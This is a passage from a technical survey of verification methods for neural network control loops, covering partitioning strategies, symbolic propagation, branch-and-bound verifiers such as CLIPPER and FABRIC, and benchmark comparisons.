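For a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables, the method was much faster than a uniform grid. The smallest grid that was enough to prove the quadrotor would avoid an obstacle had five parts per axis, or 15,625 cells.

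| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s |
| Uniform grid, faster setup of the linear programs | 2,064 s |
| Uniform grid, also skipping programs that cannot change the result | 1,365 s |
| Guided splitting with a budget of 750 cells, and both improvements | 28 s |

The paper claims a speedup of over 100 times by comparing the first and last rows, but guided splitting itself accounts for a factor of about 49. The proof also covers any horizon. The one-step backward bound contains every state that can reach the target in one step, and it lies entirely inside the target, so no state can enter the target from outside.

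Sampling is less reliable in high dimensions. If the true set spans a tenth of the backreachable box along each axis, 1,000 random states include about ten from the true set in two dimensions, but almost certainly none in six. Missing samples distort the ranking, and a cell that contains unsampled states from the true set stays feasible however often the algorithm cuts it.

### The error floor

On the double integrator, guided splitting took two seconds to reduce the error to that of a 100 × 100 uniform grid. A 12 × 12 grid took five seconds and still had a larger error. The error of the 100 × 100 grid, which the paper calls the best possible, was not zero. Rober and colleagues at first attributed this remaining error to the use of axis-aligned boxes to represent the sets.

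Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, tested that explanation by storing the sets as rotated rectangles, which fit better. With 100 guided cells, the error still levelled off above zero. They attribute the remaining error to the combination of imperfect shapes and the network bounds at later steps. When the algorithm computes the set two steps before the target, splitting tightens the network bounds for the first of those steps. For the second step, the algorithm bounds the network with a single pair of linear functions that must hold over the whole one-step set, because a state can land anywhere in that set.

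A constructed example shows the effect. A car moves one unit along a road per step, so $z' = z + 1$, and a network with three ReLU neurons steers it sideways according to its position, $y' = y + h(z)$, where

$$h(z) = -2\max(0, z+2) + 4\max(0, z+1.5) - 4\max(0, z+0.5).$$

As $z$ goes from $-2$ to $-1$, $h$ falls from 0 to $-1$ and returns to 0. From $-1$ to 0, it rises to 1 and returns to 0. The two sideways moves cancel, so a car that starts with $z$ between $-2$ and $-1$ is back at its original $y$ after two steps. The target is $z$ in $[0,1]$ and $y$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so a car that reaches it must also have had $y$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$ two steps earlier.

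1. One step before the target, the smallest box around the true set is $z$ in $[-1,0]$ and $y$ in $[-1.1, 0.1]$. Suppose the algorithm finds exactly this box.
2. Over the box, $h$ has a peak of 1 at $z=-0.5$ and is 0 at both ends. A straight line above it must be at least 1 at the peak, and a straight line below it can be at most 0 there. At $z=-0.5$, the network bounds therefore allow any sideways move between 0 and 1.
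3. Two steps before the target, consider the state $z=-1.5$, $y=1.1$. The network moves it by $-1$, to $z=-0.5$, $y=0.1$. Splitting makes this step exact.
4. The bounds then allow a sideways move of 0, which puts the car in the target at $y=0.1$. The real network moves it by 1, to $y=1.1$, and it misses.

The bound must include this state and, by a similar argument at the ends of the road section, states down to $y=-1.1$. The computed range is $[-1.1, 1.1]$, which is 11 times too wide, and it stays that wide with any number of backreachable cells.

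Cutting the target once, at $z=0.5$, removes the error. The cars that reach each half of the target cross only straight sections of $h$, so the network bounds are exact and both halves give $y$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. A better shape for the one-step set helps less, because the true set contains both $(-1, 0.1)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. Any convex set around the true set therefore contains $(-0.5, 0.1)$, and the bound still reaches $y=1.1$.

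### The hybrid method

HyBReach-LP+, the algorithm in the hybrid paper, splits both sets.

1. Cut the target set into a uniform grid.
2. For each target cell, go back one step at a time. At each step, split the backreachable set with the guided method, run CROWN on every cell and solve the linear programs.
3. Put a box around the result and run CROWN on that box, to get the network bounds for use in the earlier steps.
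4. At each step, take the union over all target cells.

Rober and colleagues compared splitting only the target set, splitting only the backreachable set, and a hybrid of the two. They tested all three on the double integrator over five steps, with the ten-neuron controller from the earlier forward analysis. They averaged the final error over five randomly placed target sets and plotted it against computation time. Splitting only the target set did worst because the backreachable sets stayed large. Splitting only the backreachable set did better until its error stopped falling. The hybrid's error was nearly an order of magnitude lower than either method's at equal computation time.

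Two of the settings show why splitting the target set as well need not take longer. One used 144 backreachable cells and no target splitting, and its error was at the floor. The other used a 4 × 4 target grid with nine backreachable cells for each part, and its error approached zero. Both have 144 combinations, so by the formula above both need up to 2,880 linear programs.

The target grid has to be fine enough for the error to keep falling. With a 2 × 2 target grid, adding backreachable cells lowered the error sharply, but the error then leveled off again. With nine backreachable cells, refining the target grid kept lowering the error over the range the researchers tried.

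Splitting the target doesn't always remove the error floor. An example is $x' = x + u$ with $u = 1 - 2\max(0,x)$, so that $x' = 1 - |x|$, and the state limited to $[-1,1]$. Every target point between 0 and 1 has two predecessors, one on each side of zero. For the target $[0.1, 0.2]$, the one-step set is two short intervals at the ends of the box $[-0.9, 0.9]$. Under the network bounds over that box, every state in it could reach 0.1. The two-step bound is therefore $[-1,1]$, although the real states all lie within $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Smaller target cells have the same problem, but keeping the two intervals separate would solve it.

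The hybrid experiments cover only two state variables. Halving each axis of a six-variable target makes 64 target cells, and each needs its own backward pass.

### Shrinking the set instead of splitting it

The backreachable set is large because it ignores the network, but step 3 of the basic method returns a smaller set, and running CROWN on that set is just as valid. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) repeats the calculation on the smaller set, then on each new set it produces. It also stores the sets as polytopes, using the faces of the target to choose the directions. On the double integrator, this gave 371 times less error than the first method of Rober, Everett and How in a similar time, about 0.3 seconds, without any splitting. On the ground robot, 15 rounds with only four target cells proved that the robot never hits the obstacle from any state outside it.

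*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends this refinement to nonlinear systems, within a verifier that combines forward and backward analysis.

Refinement cannot remove the error in the weaving car example, because it uses convex polytopes and the bound would still reach $y=1.1$. DRIP can be combined with target splitting, as in the robot test.

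### Testing for a floor before choosing cells

In a backward analysis, a few simulations can show whether splitting the backreachable set is worthwhile. Each simulation starts from a state in that set and applies the network's real control for one step. A linear program then checks whether the state could reach the target under the existing bounds for the later steps. If it could, no splitting at the current step will remove that state from the bound. If such a state also lies in the initial set, the safety proof will fail however the algorithm chooses its cells. In the car example, the state $z=-1.5$, $y=1.1$ could reach the target under these bounds, although a simulation shows that it misses.

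Splitting the initial set in a forward analysis works more like splitting the target. Each cell keeps its own bounds to the end of the horizon, so smaller cells tighten the network bounds at every step. The equivalent test is to run the propagator on a single starting point, the smallest possible cell. Without noise, closed-loop CROWN returns just the trajectory, up to rounding, so finer splitting can bring the error toward zero. With noise, the bound for a single point still has a width that no splitting of the initial set can remove.

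A forward method that merges its cells into one box at every step needs a different test, because a single point has nothing to merge. The simplest test is to run a very fine grid over a few steps, as Rober and colleagues did with their 100 × 100 grid, and see where the error stops falling. An algorithm that chooses cells better would reach that level with fewer cells but couldn't go below it.

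## Branch-and-bound over the whole closed loop: the verifiers of 2026

The forward methods described so far mostly compute one step, store the result as a box or polytope, and start the next step from it. This loses information about how the state variables depend on one another and on the initial state. Splitting the initial set reduces the resulting error because the lost dependences matter less over a small box. Newer verifiers keep these dependences over many steps and split only to reduce the error that remains.

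### Concrete and symbolic propagation

In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) call the step-by-step method concrete propagation. Symbolic propagation treats $t$ steps of the loop as one large function of the initial state and substitutes CROWN's linear bounds backwards from step $t$ to step 0, without computing a box at the steps in between.

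The system that rotates its state by 45 degrees per step shows the difference between concrete and symbolic propagation. After eight steps, concrete propagation gave a box 16 times as wide as the true set. Symbolic propagation multiplies the eight rotations together first, which gives the identity, so it returns the exact square from one cell. Concrete propagation needs 1,500 cells per axis, or 2.25 million in total, to get within 0.01 of the true set, and all of that splitting only compensates for the error from boxing the set between steps.

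Symbolic propagation doesn't remove the error from the neurons. CROWN needs a range for each neuron at each step to choose its linear bounds, and these ranges often come from a concrete pass. If that pass is very loose by step 10, a neuron whose input always has the same sign may appear to change sign. Its linear bounds are then looser, and backward substitution carries the error through to the final bounds. Symbolic propagation also takes more computation, because bounding step $t$ means working back through $t$ copies of the loop. Bounding each of 52 steps this way takes 1,378 copies, compared with 52 for concrete propagation.

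### Refining only where a constraint fails

CARV, the algorithm of Rober and How, uses symbolic propagation only when the safety check needs it.

1. Compute the next set from the previous one in a single concrete step.
2. If the new set satisfies the constraints, go on to the next step.
3. If it doesn't, look back up to $k_{\max}$ steps for a set that came from a symbolic calculation, and recompute the current set directly from that one.
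4. If the check still fails, return to the initial set and work forward in symbolic jumps of up to $k_{\max}$ steps. If this fails too, stop without a proof.

CARV does not tighten a loose set that stays clear of the obstacles, because the looseness does no harm there. The main test used a ground robot with three state variables, a controller with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons, two round obstacles and a horizon of 52 steps.

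| Method | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of 6 × 6 × 18 cells | 540 s | Proved safe |
| Symbolic at every step | 390 s for 40 steps | Ran out of memory |
| Symbolic every 10 steps, on a fixed schedule | 9.71 s | No proof |
| CARV with jumps of up to 10 steps | 9.32 s | Proved safe |

CARV needed only concrete steps until about step 35, when a set touched the second obstacle. The fixed schedule took nearly the same time, but two of its sets near the end overlapped an obstacle. Rober and How tried jump lengths from 6 to 24 steps. The fixed schedule succeeded only with 8, while CARV succeeded with every length they tried from 8 upwards. CARV also handled larger obstacles. The grid's proof held until the obstacles' radii had grown by 0.11, and CARV's held up to 0.29 with jumps of 24 steps. No method that stores axis-aligned boxes can go beyond 0.33 here.

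Rober and How left guided partitioning out of the comparison because it can take many iterations to converge, and they found a working grid by trial and error. Their results therefore don't show directly how GSG would do. But the grid took about 0.83 seconds per cell, and at that rate GSG could make about 11 propagator calls in CARV's 9.32 seconds, enough for six cells. To match CARV's time, GSG would have to succeed with those six cells where the grid used 648.

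Rober and How also mention TTT, a 2024 method by Sidrane and Tumova that schedules symbolic steps to fit a time budget. It ignores the constraints, so it may use that time on steps where the set is far from any obstacle.

### One graph for the whole loop

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine symbolic propagation with branch-and-bound, a search that splits a problem into subproblems and drops each one as soon as its bound settles it. The Moore-Skelboe algorithm is an early example. Their verifier, CLIPPER, unrolls the loop into a single graph whose inputs are the initial state and the disturbance at every step. Each step adds a copy of the controller, a node for each nonlinear function in the dynamics, and a linear layer that computes

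$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \delta\,\bigl(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is the length of the step, $F$ the dynamics without control and $\epsilon_t$ the disturbance. A horizon of 50 steps puts 50 copies of the network in the graph.

CROWN can bound neurons with straight lines, but a function such as speed times the cosine of the heading needs a separate bounding method. CLIPPER stores a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid, chosen so that the linear pieces between these points enclose the function. It then replaces the pieces with one linear function below and one above. For an upper function with slope $a$, the smallest valid offset is the largest value of $U(p) - a \cdot p$ over the grid points $p$, where $U(p)$ is the upper value at $p$. Any slope gives a sound bound with this offset, because a linear function above the upper values at the grid points is also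 above the pieces between them. CLIPPER uses 50 gradient steps to find good slopes.

For $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ with grid points at $-1$, 0 and 1, the upper values are 1, 0 and 1, and the lower values can be 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. With slope 0, the upper and lower lines are $y = 1$ and $y = -0.25$, which are 1.25 apart. After a cut at zero, slope 1 on the right half gives $y = x$ and $y = x - 0.25$, which are 0.25 apart.

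Relaxing a whole product at once is fast but fairly loose. On a simple car benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues also tried breaking each product into simpler functions and relaxing those separately. This reduced the volume of the set at step 15 by a factor of 3.3, but the calculation took seven times as long.

### Splitting a later state

A CLIPPER subproblem combines a cell of inputs, limits on individual state variables at later steps, and a permitted range for each split neuron. It covers all trajectories that satisfy these conditions. Cutting a ReLU neuron's range at zero fixes whether it is on or off. Cutting the state at step 0 is ordinary splitting of the initial set.

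Cutting at a later step can remove relaxation error that a grid on the initial set only reduces. Suppose a mass has position $p$ and velocity $v$, both starting in $[-1,1]$, and moves by $p' = p + v$. At the next step the controller computes $|p'|$ with two neurons that switch at $p' = 0$. One cut at $p' = 0$ gives two cells in which the neurons are linear, so their relaxation is exact. In the initial square, this cut corresponds to the diagonal line $p + v = 0$. The line crosses $n$ cells of an $n \times n$ grid, and in each of them the upper bound on $|p'|$ is still up to $2/n$ too high.

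The later cut loses the correlations at that one step in exchange for tighter relaxations afterwards. For each cell of the split state, Akinwande and colleagues restart the analysis from a box, compute new ranges for the rest of the horizon, and run the symbolic pass over the remaining steps only. In the example, the restart box is $[-2,2] \times [-1,1]$, with area 8, whereas the true states fill a slanted parallelogram of area 4.

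Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER with cuts allowed at any step and with cuts only at step 0, using up to 96 children in each case. Allowing cuts at any step made the final set's volume 1.4 times smaller on the car, which has four state variables, and 1.7 times smaller on a rotating rigid body with six. That makes the sets about 8% or 9% narrower along each axis. These runs also took 25% and 15% longer, respectively, so the gain at equal time would be smaller.

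### Choosing what to cut

CLIPPER repeats the following steps.

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute bounds on the quantity that decides the property.
2. If the bounds prove the property, drop the subproblem.
3. If the algorithm finds an actual input that violates the property, return that input and stop.
4. Otherwise score every available cut, make the one with the highest score, and put both children on the list.

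When the list is empty, the property holds for all inputs.

The scoring rule, MUNI, works backwards through the graph to compute the gradient of the bound at each node, which measures how strongly the bound responds to a small change there. The score is the size of this gradient, so MUNI can compare cuts in the initial set, later states and neurons on one scale. It cuts at the midpoint of the node's range, or at the nearest grid line if the node belongs to the dynamics. MUNI chooses cuts without simulation, and the verifier uses individual points only in step 3.

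CLIPPER's listing doesn't specify the order of the subproblems. For a property that holds, the order doesn't affect the total work, because every subproblem has to be settled and progress on one doesn't help another. The order matters for GSG only because its budget can run out before it finishes.

MUNI has a weakness similar to GSG's. As described, its score does not account for how loose the relaxation is at a node. In the loop $x' = 2x$, the gradient with respect to the initial state is 1,024 after ten steps, although the bound is already exact. If the system also has a second variable with a small gradient and a loosely relaxed nonlinear term, MUNI cuts the first variable, which does not tighten the bound.

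Verifiers for networks without a feedback loop often guard against this by computing the bounds for a short list of promising cuts and making the one that helps most. This look-ahead would have kept GSG away from the corner of the six-input cube. Akinwande and colleagues leave stronger scoring rules to future work.

### Twelve benchmarks

The main test uses the 2025 benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. Akinwande and colleagues converted all the systems to discrete time and ran CLIPPER on a desktop with a 16-core AMD processor, 64 GB of memory and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics card. They compared it with CORA, immrax, CROWN-Reach (which combines CROWN with polynomial bounds on the plant) and two solvers, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, that encode the loop as a mixed-integer linear program.

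| Benchmark | States | Steps | Hidden layers | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 s | immrax, 10.0 s |
| Cart 1 | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 s | CORA, 2.0 s |
| Cart 2* | 4 | 10 | 3 × 20 | 0.3 s | CROWN-Reach, 0.8 s |
| Cart 3* | 4 | 10 | 3 × 20 | 0.1 s | CROWN-Reach, 0.7 s |
| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 2 × 25 | 0.2 s | CORA and OVERTVerify, 0.7 s |
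| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 100, 100, 20 | 14.6 s | immrax, 61.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 s | CROWN-Reach, 2.4 s |
| Car (unicycle model) | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | 79.1 s | CORA, 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 865.1 s | CORA, 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 105.5 s | CORA, 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | Failed | None |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | Failed | None |

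(An asterisk marks a specification that doesn't hold. The times in those rows are for computing the sets.)

CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve, CORA eight, immrax seven and the other three tools four each. The mixed-integer solvers accept only controllers with piecewise-linear activations, which excludes most of the suite. On the car, they needed 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. No tool proved anything about the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. The spacecraft has only four state variables, so dimension isn't the only obstacle.

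These results provide little evidence about neuron splitting because MUNI never selected a neuron to split on any of these systems. The controllers are small, and most of the error came from relaxing the dynamics. On the car, only 7 of the 500 neurons could change sign during the first concrete pass.

The proofs cover the discretised systems, and the discretisation can be crude. For cart 1, the published settings are 20 steps of one second, and every state variable must stay within $\pm2$. The cart's position and velocity follow $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_1 + 0.1 \sin x_3$, and start near 0.65 and −0.65. With one-second steps, the position is near −1.3 after two steps and between about −3.0 and −2.4 after three, whatever the controller does. Several tools proved a property that is false under these settings, so the runs must have used a shorter step. Steps of 0.1 seconds, which the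 same group used for this cart in the FABRIC experiments, would fit the result, but 20 of them cover only two seconds instead of 20.

### Sets that keep their shape

CORA did better than CLIPPER on the car and both navigation problems, and it returned the smallest final set on six benchmarks, against two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues attribute much of this to the shape of the sets. CLIPPER returns axis-aligned boxes, which fit badly when the heading changes and the set rotates. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can rotate and bend. But CORA's computation grows quickly with the number of state variables, and it failed on the airplane and attitude control benchmarks.

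A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map, and a constrained zonotope is the image of only those points of the cube that satisfy some linear equations. Zhang and Xu (2022) use these sets in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* to compute both exact and outer reachable sets for linear plants with neural network controllers, and extend the method to nonlinear plants. Exact sets become hard to compute because each on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons can produce a separate piece, and $k$ neurons whose inputs change sign allow up to $2^k$ patterns.

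A hybrid zonotope stores such a union as one object by adding variables that can only be −1 or 1. Akinwande and colleagues list the hybrid zonotope work of Siefert, Bird and others among the combinatorial methods for these systems. Letting one of the two-valued variables range over the whole interval $[-1,1]$ still gives an outer bound. For a ReLU neuron with inputs in $[-1,1]$, keeping the variable two-valued gives the neuron's exact graph, and relaxing it gives a region that contains at least the triangle with corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Keeping more variables two-valued makes the set tighter but every later check slower, so the user chooses how many neurons to treat exactly, much as a partitioner chooses how many cells to make.

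### Cells that simulations had already sorted

Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system whose controller works from images. The state is the distance to a stopped obstacle and the car's speed. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak divided this state space into a 100 × 100 grid and ran 5,000 simulations in each cell. A crash rules out a safety proof for that cell, so they tried to verify only the remaining cells, unrolling the loop for up to three steps. This left 3,868 cells with neither a crash nor a proof.

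These simulations look for violations, unlike SG's. When one finds a crash, the verifier avoids splitting that cell, because splitting could never prove it safe.

CLIPPER settled 1,116 of the 3,868 cells, using 120 hours on an NVIDIA H100 graphics card. The paper reports that its three methods settled 1,105, 44 and 9 cells, with some overlap. If these counts follow the order in which the methods appear, nearly all the progress came from a simple check of whether drag alone would stop the car in time if the controller never braked, which doesn't require analysing the network. In that case, concrete and symbolic propagation settled only a few dozen cells. The other 2,752 cells remain open, and the researchers expect them to need neuron splits, which MUNI didn't choose here either.

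### Analysing from both ends

FABRIC, the March 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, shortens the horizon each analysis must cover by running $F$ steps forward from the initial set and $B$ steps backward from the obstacle or goal, where $F + B$ is the full horizon.

To prove that the system avoids an obstacle, the backward analysis computes an outer bound on all states that might enter the obstacle within $B$ steps. The forward sets must not intersect the obstacle at any step up to $F$, and the last forward set must also not intersect the backward set. A proof that the system reaches a goal requires the last forward set to lie inside an inner bound on the states that reach the goal.

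Samples help to find the inner bounds. The method that did best overall, CRISP, works as follows.

1. Compute an outer bound on the states that can reach the goal.
2. Spread sample points evenly through it and label each one by whether it is certain to land in the goal.
3. Find the largest box inside the convex hull of the successful points.
4. Run a forward analysis on this box, and accept the box if the computed image lies in the goal. Otherwise go back to step 2 and sample within the box.

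As in SG, the proof doesn't rest on the samples, but it matters where they fall. BURNS, an earlier method for inner bounds, drew up to 50 million samples from the whole operating domain of the attitude benchmark and struggled to find successful points. The domain has a volume of about 593,000, and the largest inner set that CRISP certified has a volume of about 0.0007. If 50 million samples were drawn uniformly from the domain, the expected number landing in a set of that size would be 0.06. CRISP avoids this problem by sampling only inside the outer bound. On the easier cart benchmark, BURNS returned larger sets than CRISP, although without a separate check that they are sound.

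The table compares FABRIC with forward analysis alone for the medium-sized controllers. One forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

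Counting both runs, FABRIC was 2.2 times faster on the car, but took almost twice as long on attitude control and over seven times as long on the cart. With the largest controller, its speedup on the car grew to 3.7 times. Akinwande and colleagues set the number of backward steps by hand for each benchmark and leave automating this choice to future work, so someone with a new system can't tell in advance whether the backward steps will save time.

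*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) first outlined this strategy two months earlier. It contains no results, but it includes the three methods for inner bounds under other names. It defines only one kind of backward set, the states from which every disturbance leads into the target. This set is right for a goal but not for an obstacle, because it omits states from which only some disturbances cause a crash. The FABRIC paper defines separate sets for goals and obstacles.

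### Simulations in current tools

The 2026 edition of the competition used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four participating tools without mentioning a sampled hull or any other use of simulations to choose cells. CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it confirms the run with a reachability calculation, because an ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors. Otherwise it tries to prove the property. CROWN-Reach also searches for violations by sampling, and it refines its sets by splitting the initial states with branch-and-bound. JuliaReach tests a suspicious starting point by computing a set around its trajectory. The fourth tool, immrax, uses its interval method and a newer one based on polytopes.

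*BernBRS* (2026), which computes backward sets for networks with Bernstein polynomial activations, uses samples to place its cuts in the neurons. It keeps its subproblems in a queue and takes those with the largest estimated volume first. It scores cuts in the inputs and in the neurons by how much they are estimated to tighten the bound, and when neurons score higher, it cuts several at once. To place these cuts, it runs uniform samples through the network and uses the mean and standard deviation of each chosen neuron's value to mark a narrow central interval.

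Cutting each of $p$ neurons into a low, a central and a high part would normally give $3^p$ children. *BernBRS* nests the cuts instead. It makes one child where the first neuron is low and one where it is high, then cuts the second neuron only where the first is central, and so on. This gives at most $2p+1$ children, or 11 instead of 243 for five neurons. The children cover every case wherever the central intervals lie, so the bound stays sound.
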